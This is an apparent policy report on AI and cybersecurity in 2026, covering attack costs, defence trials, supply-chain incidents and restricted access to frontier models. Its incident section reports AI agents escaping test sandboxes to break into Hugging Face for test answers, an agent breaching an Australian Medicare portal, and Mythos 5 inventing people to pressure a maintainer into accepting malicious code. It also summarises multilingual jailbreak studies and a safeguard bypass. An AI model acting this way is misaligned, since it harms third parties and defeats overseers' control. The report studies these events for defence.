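The estimate also assumes that attackers have only open-weight models. Attackers who buy access to a closed model from an illegal reseller don't have to wait, though they may still run into its safeguards. An excluded hospital also has no head start, because it gets its own tool for finding flaws on the same day the attackers get theirs.

The lag between open and frontier models can shorten while the difference in ability grows. AISI found that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months by spring 2026, compared with every eight months before, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. At the old pace, a lag of six to ten months left the best open model with 42% to 59% of the frontier's capability. At the new pace, a lag of four to seven months leaves it with 30% to 50%. This calculation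 reduces many skills to one number, but it suggests that excluded defenders now catch up to a given capability sooner, yet are further behind the frontier while they wait.

Price is a smaller barrier. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would pay about $140 per success. In the earlier example of a small clinic, an attack costing $300 was profitable. The human work of choosing a victim and collecting a ransom would add to the cost.

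### Finding flaws and fixing them

The largest public experiment on defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. For the August 2025 final, the organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs totalling about 54 million lines of code.

The seven finalists' systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost $152 on average. The models behind these systems were much weaker than those of late 2026, so similar systems could probably do better now.

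Such systems could help most with volunteer maintainers' backlogs of unread security reports. A report that comes with a demonstration of the flaw and a tested patch takes far less time to check than a warning alone. DARPA also had the finalists release their systems as open-source software, so no one has to buy a licence to use them.

But no system in the contest had to get its patches installed, which is where weak institutions usually get stuck. The organisers could also run each patched program to see whether the flaw was gone and everything else still worked. Old government systems often have no such tests, and without them a technician can't easily tell a good patch from one that breaks something else, such as payroll.

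### An assistant for the technician

Most security work involves judging what happened and what to do about it. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Microsoft Security Copilot*, gave some participants an AI assistant and others none. The participants had to summarise an attack, explain a suspicious script, write a report and choose a response. Microsoft published these results for novices and, in early 2024, for experienced analysts:

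| Group | Gain in accuracy with AI | Gain in speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| New to security work | 44% | 26% |
| Experienced analysts | 7% | 22% |

The least skilled gained far more in accuracy, while the gains in speed were similar. Suppose novices at a clinic normally get 50 answers in 100 right and experts at a bank get 80. If both had the assistant, the novices would get 72 and the experts about 86, so the gap would shrink from 30 answers to 14. If only the bank could afford the assistant, the gap would grow to 36.

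Microsoft was testing its own product on tasks that suited its features. Experts also had less room to improve. The main reason for caution, though, is that the researchers knew the right answers, whereas a hospital technician who asks whether an intruder has gone can't look up the answer and may not recognise a bad one.

Two programming experiments are relevant to that danger, though both used early models. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. *Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2023) had 58 students write a program and found little harm. Students with an assistant introduced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Current models make fewer mistakes, which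 would reduce the harm from trusting them blindly but might also lead people to check their output less.

The most useful trial for this question would give a current model to technicians in small offices and let only half of them call an expert. Neither Microsoft's trials nor the programming experiments made that comparison. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes its trial of frontier models in its own defence, but this is a case study of a well-staffed organisation. The large gain for novices is therefore well supported in exercises with known answers, but remains unproven in an office where nobody can check the work.

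Attackers need a checker less than defenders do. If an attacker's model guesses a password wrongly, the login fails and the model tries something else for a few cents. If a defender's model wrongly identifies a ward computer as infected, it might shut the computer down during an operation. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon's argument is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it fits the difference between the contest, which had automatic checks, and the office, which usually doesn't.

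### Safeguards in other languages

A closed model's safeguards protect everyone only if they work in every language. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) compared GPT-4's responses to 520 harmful requests in English and in translation. In English, GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of them. When the requests were translated into four languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, 79% succeeded in at least one language. An attacker gets four tries per request in that figure, but 53% succeeded in Zulu alone, which is more than fifty times the English rate.

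*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) found that ordinary users received harmful answers about three times as often in languages with little available data as in languages with plenty. In 2025, government AI institutes from several countries ran similar tests in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, but the difference was far smaller than in the GPT-4 experiment and varied with the type of harm. The institutes used different models and requests from the earlier studies, so the results can't show how much safeguards have improved.

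This weakness matters most for closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks in English, so attackers who use it have no reason to translate their requests. As open-weight models improve, stronger safeguards in Swahili will stop a smaller share of attacks, although they will still protect people who use closed models for ordinary purposes.

Tools that detect AI-written text can mistake human writing for AI. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. They treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI. The detectors are now old and the essays were in English, so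 the experiment is only indirect evidence about languages with little data. But a ministry whose staff and suppliers write English as a second or third language should test any such filter on its own mail before letting it block messages, because a filter with that error rate would block most of their legitimate messages and staff would soon switch it off.

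## Incident reports: how failures travel along the AI supply chain

AISI's ranges test whether a model can take over a simulated network, but they can't measure *q*, the chance that a failure at one organisation reaches another, because a simulated network has no customers who could lose a service or install a corrupted file. Real incidents give at least a rough idea of *q*. For each one, it helps to ask which organisation the failure entered through, whether that organisation lacked security capacity, how far the harm travelled and what stopped it.

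### Poisoned packages

Miasma is a real case of the kind of attack imagined in the Datefold example. It is a *worm*, malicious software that spreads by copying itself, and it steals developers' passwords and keys. According to SecurityWeek's *Over 100 NPM, PyPI Packages Hit in New Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attacks*, Miasma is a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm in use since September 2025. The group behind Shai-Hulud released its source code in mid-May 2026, and the first copies appeared shortly afterwards. The new variants hit more than 100 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and PyPI, the main registry for Python, which most AI software is written in.

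Between 29 May and 9 June, Dataminr, an American company that sells security alerts, counted 32 packages from the business software company Red Hat and 57 from other publishers that were infected with the Miasma worm. The worm also put 73 of Microsoft's code repositories out of action. Someone then released the worm's code, which includes attacks on 15 AI coding assistants. GitGuardian, another security company, reports that the worm reached a software kit from Vapi, which makes voice agents.

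Red Hat and Microsoft have plenty of security capacity, but the victim of a later wave may have lacked it. On 24 June, attackers took over one maintainer's npm account and updated more than 20 packages in under three seconds, according to *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's incident response team. Microsoft discovered the attack. ThaiCERT published its notice on 29 June, so anyone who relied on ThaiCERT for warnings learned of the attack five days after it happened.

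The number of infected packages is a poor measure of harm, because a package with a dozen users counts as much as one with ten million. A second worm, IronWorm, infected 36 packages in early June, slightly more than Miasma infected at Red Hat, but GitGuardian notes that defenders stopped IronWorm before it reached any widely used package.

The best-documented attack on a weak maintainer is an older one, on XZ Utils, a free compression program included in nearly every version of Linux. One overworked volunteer had maintained it for years. Someone spent more than two years earning his trust by contributing useful code, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to share control. In early 2024 the newcomer added a backdoor into machines that ran the program. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it that March, before most Linux users had received the bad version, while investigating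 why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. The volunteer was a weak link in the strict sense, because without Freund's discovery the failure of his one project would have reached machines all over the world.

### A data supplier and a chip supplier

The best-known breach at the data layer hit a large firm rather than a small, poorly defended one. Mercor, a San Francisco company that investors valued at $10 billion in 2025, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data. In spring 2026 it confirmed a breach and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by poisoned versions of LiteLLM, an open-source package that connects programs to AI models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and other clients had to ask whether the thieves had learned their training methods.

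In this case, the weakness was further upstream. The small start-up that maintains LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised security scanner that it used to check its own code. The harm spread from the package to Mercor and then to Mercor's clients. Secrets leaked, but there is no public evidence that anyone altered the training data. A breach at a small labelling firm in a lower-wage country would be a better test of the danger at this layer, but such a firm might not notice a breach and could lose its contracts if it announced one.

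At the chip layer, *ransomware*, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, hit MKS Instruments, an American supplier of parts for chip-making machines, in February 2023. MKS expected to lose at least $200 million in sales that quarter. Applied Materials, which builds such machines, warned investors that an attack on one of its suppliers would cut its own quarterly sales by about $250 million. It didn't name the supplier, but the timing pointed to MKS, so the customer seems to have lost at least as much as the victim. MKS had annual sales of about $3.5 billion and could afford security staff. The attack put other companies at risk because they couldn't quickly buy MKS's parts elsewhere.

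### Agents that broke in by themselves

Martin reports that in several incidents in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, with no criminal involved. The models usually used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

The most serious of these incidents began inside OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. It had made the models less likely to refuse requests and cut the models off from the internet, except for a tool that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that tool and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI (2026) published this account on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible.

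Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, spread to several groups of internal machines over a weekend, and reached some internal datasets and several access credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public and confirmed that its own published software was clean. AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and other AI tools sorted through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days.

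Even so, when the investigators first tried leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack code. The investigators switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. Few hospitals or ministries could have set it up during an attack.

OpenAI was the weak link in this case, although it has more money and specialists than almost any other organisation in the AI supply chain. It says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, but iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. The accounts could both be true if the team discovered the activity late. The models also used accounts on four other services during the incident.

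The damage at Hugging Face was small partly because the intruder wanted little. A spy with the same access might have tried to alter a popular model without leaving a trace, and everyone who downloaded it afterwards would have received the altered version. The limited damage therefore does little to show that such intrusions are harmless, and the incident is fairly strong evidence that one central site could spread harm to very many users.

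### Ninety-seven days

The breach of the Australian Medicare portal had minor effects but took a long time to come to light. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried and failed to get unpublished data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare public health insurance scheme. The portal holds non-sensitive information, and in September there was no evidence that the agent had seen personal records, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may have been compromised.

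Documents tabled in parliament make it possible to follow the warning almost hour by hour, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) does:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
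| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of the 97-day wait, though Services Australia could have ended it at any time by noticing the intrusion itself. Services Australia isn't a weak institution by most standards. It has a security operations centre staffed day and night and, according to the Australian National Audit Office, holds data on about 27.5 million Australians.

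PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, considers the government's procedures well designed and tested for malicious attacks, but not designed for novel incidents like this one. Officials weren't sure how novel the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for the rest of government. The review also calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Nobody seems to have stopped the agent. It had probably finished its research and left, since OpenAI found no sign that it had set up lasting access.

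### A maintainer who refused

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, having deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

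The attackers in the XZ Utils case had used similar pressure over several years, while the model's whole effort took at most four days. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being alert. The 10 runs don't give a reliable rate for such behaviour, since most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent and some of the tasks had faulty instructions. The case shows how much can depend on a maintainer at the far end of the chain, who might have let the code through if she had been clearing a backlog of AI-written reports late at night.

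### Spies and a national emergency

Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts and warned the targets.

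The spies chose targets for their value, so the list of targets is little evidence of whether weak institutions are in more danger. Anthropic didn't name the targets, so outsiders can't compare those that were breached with those that weren't. The case does illustrate an advantage of concentration. Because the attackers depended on one company's model, that company could cut them off from all thirty targets at once. It couldn't have done this if they had used an open-weight model.

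Costa Rica's emergency in 2022 is closer to the kind of incident aid programmes are usually designed for. In April, the ransomware gang Conti attacked the Finance Ministry and then more than twenty other public bodies. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. The main tax and customs systems stayed down until June, so officials processed trade on paper while containers waited at the ports. At the end of May, a second gang attacked the public health service, which took its digital records offline and postponed tens of thousands of appointments. The government needed help from other countries and private companies to recover.

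The attack was a disaster for Costa Rica, whose people and businesses bore nearly all of this harm. The harm could have spread further, because Intel assembled and tested processors at a plant there, and those processors had to pass through customs. But no wider shortage of processors followed, and the attack had almost no effect on the AI supply chain.

### Fifteen hours in Virginia

On 20 October 2025, the hypothetical failure in Virginia described in the first section actually happened. Amazon runs one of the world's largest groups of data centres in the north of the state. Two automatic programs that maintained the address of a database service there interfered with each other and left the service without an address, so other software, including much of Amazon's own, could no longer find it. Engineers restored the address in about three hours, but it took about fifteen hours for everything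 to work normally again.

The Amazon outage hit British banks, the British tax office, the messaging service Signal and the AI search company Perplexity. Downdetector, a site where people report service problems, received more than 17 million reports from over 60 countries. No attacker caused the outage, and Amazon is one of the best-staffed technology companies in the world.

In July 2024, a bad update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding flights and delaying surgery. Organisations that couldn't afford CrowdStrike's product were among those whose machines didn't crash.

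### Weak members or central ones

| Incident | Where the failure entered | Was capacity lacking there? | How far the harm travelled | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miasma, 2026 | Red Hat's packages, and later one maintainer's account | Not at Red Hat, possibly for the maintainer | Over 100 packages, unknown number of users | Detection by security companies, though copies can continue |
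| XZ Utils, 2024 | A volunteer's project | Yes | Almost worldwide, but caught early | One engineer at Microsoft |
| Mercor, 2026 | A small start-up's package | Probably | To thousands of companies and some of their clients | Removal of the bad versions |
| MKS Instruments, 2023 | A large parts supplier | No | To at least one major customer, probably | Recovery by the supplier |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's test environment | No | To Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | Hugging Face's own monitoring |
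| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI's agent, then the portal | No | Hardly at all | Nobody, it seems |
| AISI test, 2026 | AISI's test environment | No | To a real project, without lasting harm | A maintainer and AISI's monitoring |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | About thirty targets | Unknown | To a few of them | Anthropic |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | Government ministries | Yes | Mostly within the country | Weeks of rebuilding, with foreign help |
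| Amazon outage, 2025 | A central cloud provider | No | To users in over 60 countries | Amazon's engineers |

How far a failure travels seems to depend more on how many others rely on the organisation than on how well it defends itself. The volunteer behind XZ Utils and the ministries of Costa Rica were both short of staff, but thousands of organisations install the volunteer's software and very few install anything made by a Costa Rican ministry. Amazon had plenty of staff, yet its failure travelled furthest.

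The effects of weak members and concentrated ones therefore depend largely on how the two combine. A poorly defended maintainer endangers others mainly because a few registries distribute her code so widely. Those registries also speed up the fix, because removing a bad version there protects everyone who hasn't yet installed it.

For loss of supply, the evidence suggests fairly clearly that concentration is a greater threat to the chain as a whole than weak members are. Amazon interrupted AI services in many countries at once, which none of the weak members in the table did. But institutions would not necessarily be safer if they left the large providers. Suppose 10,000 clinics each run their own server, with a 5% chance of a serious outage each year. About 500 of them will have one each year, at different times. If they all move to one cloud provider with a 2% chance of a serious outage,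 the average falls to 200 a year. But all 10,000 clinics will then have their outages on the same day, about once every fifty years, and none will be able to send its patients to another.

Recovery time also matters. Amazon recovered in fifteen hours, while Costa Rica's customs service took about two months. Most institutions would rather depend on Amazon, even though their combined choices leave the whole system more exposed to one failure. A backup with another provider reduces the danger but takes money and staff, so the institutions with the least capacity are the least likely to have one and can suffer the most lasting damage when a strong provider fails.

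Loss of integrity is harder to judge because the worst cases so far were near misses. The entry point was a small maintainer in some of these cases and OpenAI in another. A programme to protect the chain could start by identifying the few hundred small suppliers with the greatest reach, wherever they live. The list would include very few ministries or hospitals, and probably many people in rich countries.

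### The autumn of 2026

For most of 2026, officials warned of a rise in attacks that had not yet appeared. Software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but on 22 September Martin reported that no comparable rise in attacks had followed. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of Linux's core had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and that experts still saw no matching rise in attackers' use of flaws.

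Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and one attack reportedly compromised the European Commission. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new.

Both statements could be true. Victims often take weeks to discover and report an attack, so a rise that began in September might not have been visible by early November. The statements also used different measures. If criminals use AI for attacks they would once have carried out by hand, the number of AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply while the total barely changes.

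The total does appear to have risen in Japan. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than 7 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Some of the increase might come from shared suppliers, since a single breach at a company that stores data for three hundred shops can produce three hundred reports. On 5 December the FBI added a warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, but it gave no count comparable to Japan's.

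Attackers' use of old weaknesses fits Murphy and Stone's prediction that cheaper attacks would expose organisations that patch slowly, but it is not evidence that failures at those organisations spread to others. To find out whether they do, a regulator that counts victims would also have to record how the intruder reached each one. The figures from Britain, Japan and the United States don't include that.

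### Who gets counted

Those three countries are rich, and all three have agencies that collect reports of attacks. Businesses and government bodies in Australia reported 1,113 data breaches in 2024, up from 893 the year before, according to the Australian National Audit Office. A country that doesn't require anyone to report breaches might record a dozen. Comparing the two totals would make Australia look far less secure, even though the main difference could be that Australian law requires breaches to be reported.

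Security capacity affects how many breaches become public, even where the law is the same. Suppose a group of well-staffed banks and a group of badly staffed clinics each suffer 100 breaches. The banks detect 80 and disclose half of those, so 40 appear in the news. The clinics detect 20 and disclose a quarter of those, so 5 appear. Someone counting news reports would conclude that the banks had eight times as many breaches as the clinics.

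Large companies also avoid disclosing incidents when they can. OpenAI didn't disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in 2026, and confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, in *Fortune*). Outside victims often have no right to be told. Services Australia says in its plans that it can't legally compel other organisations to share information about breaches involving the Medicare numbers and other credentials it issues, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Australia's prime minister could at least complain to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Medicare delay. A minister in a small, poor country might not get a reply, or might never be told about an incident.

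This bias weakens the evidence both for and against the weak-link claim. Most of the incidents in the table involve American companies or the governments of rich countries, partly because they detect and publish more incidents. A small contractor may never learn that its passwords were stolen. If an attacker then uses them to break into a large client's systems, the client's security team will discover the break-in, and the public record may show only a breach at a large company.

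Investigators can partly correct for this by working backwards from victims that keep good records. Verizon, the American telecoms company, does this each year with thousands of breaches. Its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 30% involved a third party, double the previous year's share. The figure includes breaches through flaws in software from large, well-defended suppliers, so it does not measure how often weak suppliers cause harm.

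The share of clients' breaches that involve a supplier is also not an estimate of *q*. Suppose 1,000 clients suffer breaches in a year, 300 of them through a supplier, and each of those 300 came from a different supplier breach. If suppliers had 600 breaches that year, half of them spread to clients. If suppliers had 6,000, one in twenty did. The share of clients' breaches that involve a supplier is 30% in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires a count of all supplier breaches, including those at small firms, which are unlikely to detect or report them.

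## Selective access to frontier models in 2026: a natural experiment

The restrictions on AI models in 2026 offer a way to study whether better tools prevent breaches. Some defenders got a powerful model while others didn't, and for two weeks in June everyone lost access to the two newest models. This is close to a *natural experiment*, in which events outside researchers' control create groups they can compare. The breach counts from Britain, Japan and the United States don't allow such a comparison, because nobody knows which victims had better tools.

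### Ten thousand flaws and seventy-five patches

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, and would not sell it to the public. Giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a model than the public gets is called *differential access*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

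By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Most of the serious flaws it found were still waiting for somebody to deal with them:

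| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| They turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| They turned out to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched them | 75 |

About a third of the 530 reported flaws went to maintainers unchecked, because some maintainers preferred to see reports immediately. Only 14% had been patched. Anthropic points out that it may have missed some patches, and that it was still early in the 90-day period finders customarily allow before publishing a flaw. But several maintainers also told Anthropic that they had no time to spare, and some asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

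Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic expected readers to trust figures they couldn't check. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack, but his complaint about the missing details is fair.

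In three weeks that spring, companies patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who did the work, since the companies were fixing their own code with paid staff, while open-source projects usually relied on volunteers. The 2,100 may include many minor flaws, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. Still, companies with staff to act on the findings patched many more flaws with the weaker model than open-source projects short of volunteer time did with the stronger one.

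### The countries on the list

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It would not publish the list. Citing a person familiar with the matter, the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* named fourteen of the countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. The United States and Britain already had access. Anthropic confirmed only Australia's inclusion, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia’s cyber defenders*.

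None of the fourteen is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia. All but India and Switzerland were also among the eighteen close allies that the Biden administration favoured in its January 2025 AI export rules, which the Trump administration withdrew that May.

Anthropic gives a different basis for its choices, which is how many people a major attack on a partner could affect. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that number at more than 100 million for most of the new partners. This is a sensible rule for protecting the supply chain, because failures spread much further from central organisations than from weak ones. It also excludes nearly every institution with low capacity. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even eCitizen would not qualify. But reach doesn't fully explain the list. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, has well over 100 million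 users, and Brazil isn't among the fourteen countries. The list may be incomplete, and partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so we can't tell from this evidence how much politics, caution or the location of large software companies influenced the selection.

Some of the partners protect people far beyond their own countries. The Financial Times reports that they include Swift, which carries payment messages between banks around the world. The Eclipse Foundation, a European organisation that looks after open-source software used worldwide, had taken part from the start, according to FS-ISAC's *EWS* (2026).

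### When somebody else's fix protects a clinic

A clinic in a country without access can still benefit from the programme, even if no one there has heard of it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption component in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed it, and every wolfSSL user can get the fix, whether or not their country had access.

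The clinic still has to install the patch, and its release can temporarily put institutions that are slow to install it in more danger. Suppose an office has a 1% chance each month of being attacked through an unpublished flaw, or about 11% over a year. Once the patch is out, the monthly chance rises to 10% for offices that haven't installed it. An office whose machines update overnight then has almost no risk from the flaw. An office that takes two months has a 19% chance of being attacked during the delay, so it would have been safer that year if the flaw had stayed unpublished.

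With these numbers, the patch lowers an office's risk within the year only if the office installs it within about five weeks. Over several years, the patch helps even offices that install it later, because the hidden flaw would have kept adding to their risk and attackers with AI would probably have found it soon anyway. People who find flaws customarily withhold the details for about 45 days after a patch is released, but attackers can compare the old and new code on the first day.

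Fixes to shared software also don't protect software that isn't shared. No foreign partner had a reason to scan eCitizen's code. China Books Review's *Before parity* makes a similar point about China, a much stronger state. China benefits when others patch global software, but replacing foreign products with its own could leave it more exposed, because nobody else will be looking for flaws in the Chinese products. A country that builds its own systems to escape dependence therefore loses some of the protection it got from others' patches, and needs enough capacity to find and fix the flaws itself.

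An upstream patch also cannot change a default password or reach a machine so old that its manufacturer no longer issues updates. For those problems, an institution needs staff more than it needs Mythos.

### The letters of June

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released two new models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners.

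| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order creating voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government on new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model, and Anthropic switches both off worldwide |
| 26 June | The department exempts "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
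| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, while Mythos 5 is back only for some American organisations |

The letter of 12 June reached Anthropic at 5:21 in the afternoon and took effect immediately. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it shut out Americans too. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

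The American government had previously controlled chip exports and briefly planned to control model weights. But according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government had never used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to a frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal basis as doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

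### Was the shutdown justified?

Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* gives a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had gained access to models meant only for selected partners. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* mentions American suspicions that organisations in China could use the models to attack critical infrastructure.

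The case for acting quickly is stronger than Anthropic's response suggests. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and on 12 June officials could not be sure how much the bypass unlocked. The model had been out for three days, so few institutions relied on it. A pause would have been much more disruptive six months later. Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably eventually find a bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

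This bypass turned out to be minor. It got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but most of those models were publicly available, so the government could repeat the test.

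The restriction also didn't match the danger well. A bypass that works abroad also works in the United States. A licence based on nationality excludes honest foreigners more reliably than it excludes attackers, because spies and criminals can use stolen American accounts, while a foreign hospital will normally obey the law.

Matthew Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers the lost time the greatest harm. American developers had a few months' lead that defenders could use to fix flaws before China had a similar model. He argues for giving the tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too. Security leaders also asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that they put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The argument is strongest for organisations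 that write software. A clinic that is months behind on its patches would gain little from a few weeks' early access to a tool that finds more flaws.

### Access since July

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. A large company can have a specialist rephrase a blocked request or try another tool, but a lone technician may not understand why the filter blocked it.

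OpenAI's access programme followed a similar course. In the spring, OpenAI gave its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a larger group of partners than Anthropic's, according to the Financial Times and Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that in late June the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. OpenAI's wider programme had given defenders excluded from Anthropic's an alternative, but the US government could now influence both programmes.

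In August, Anthropic began sharing Mythos 5's findings without giving direct access to the model. Business customers could have it scan their code, and security companies could build it into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. Anthropic later offered up to $15 million to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

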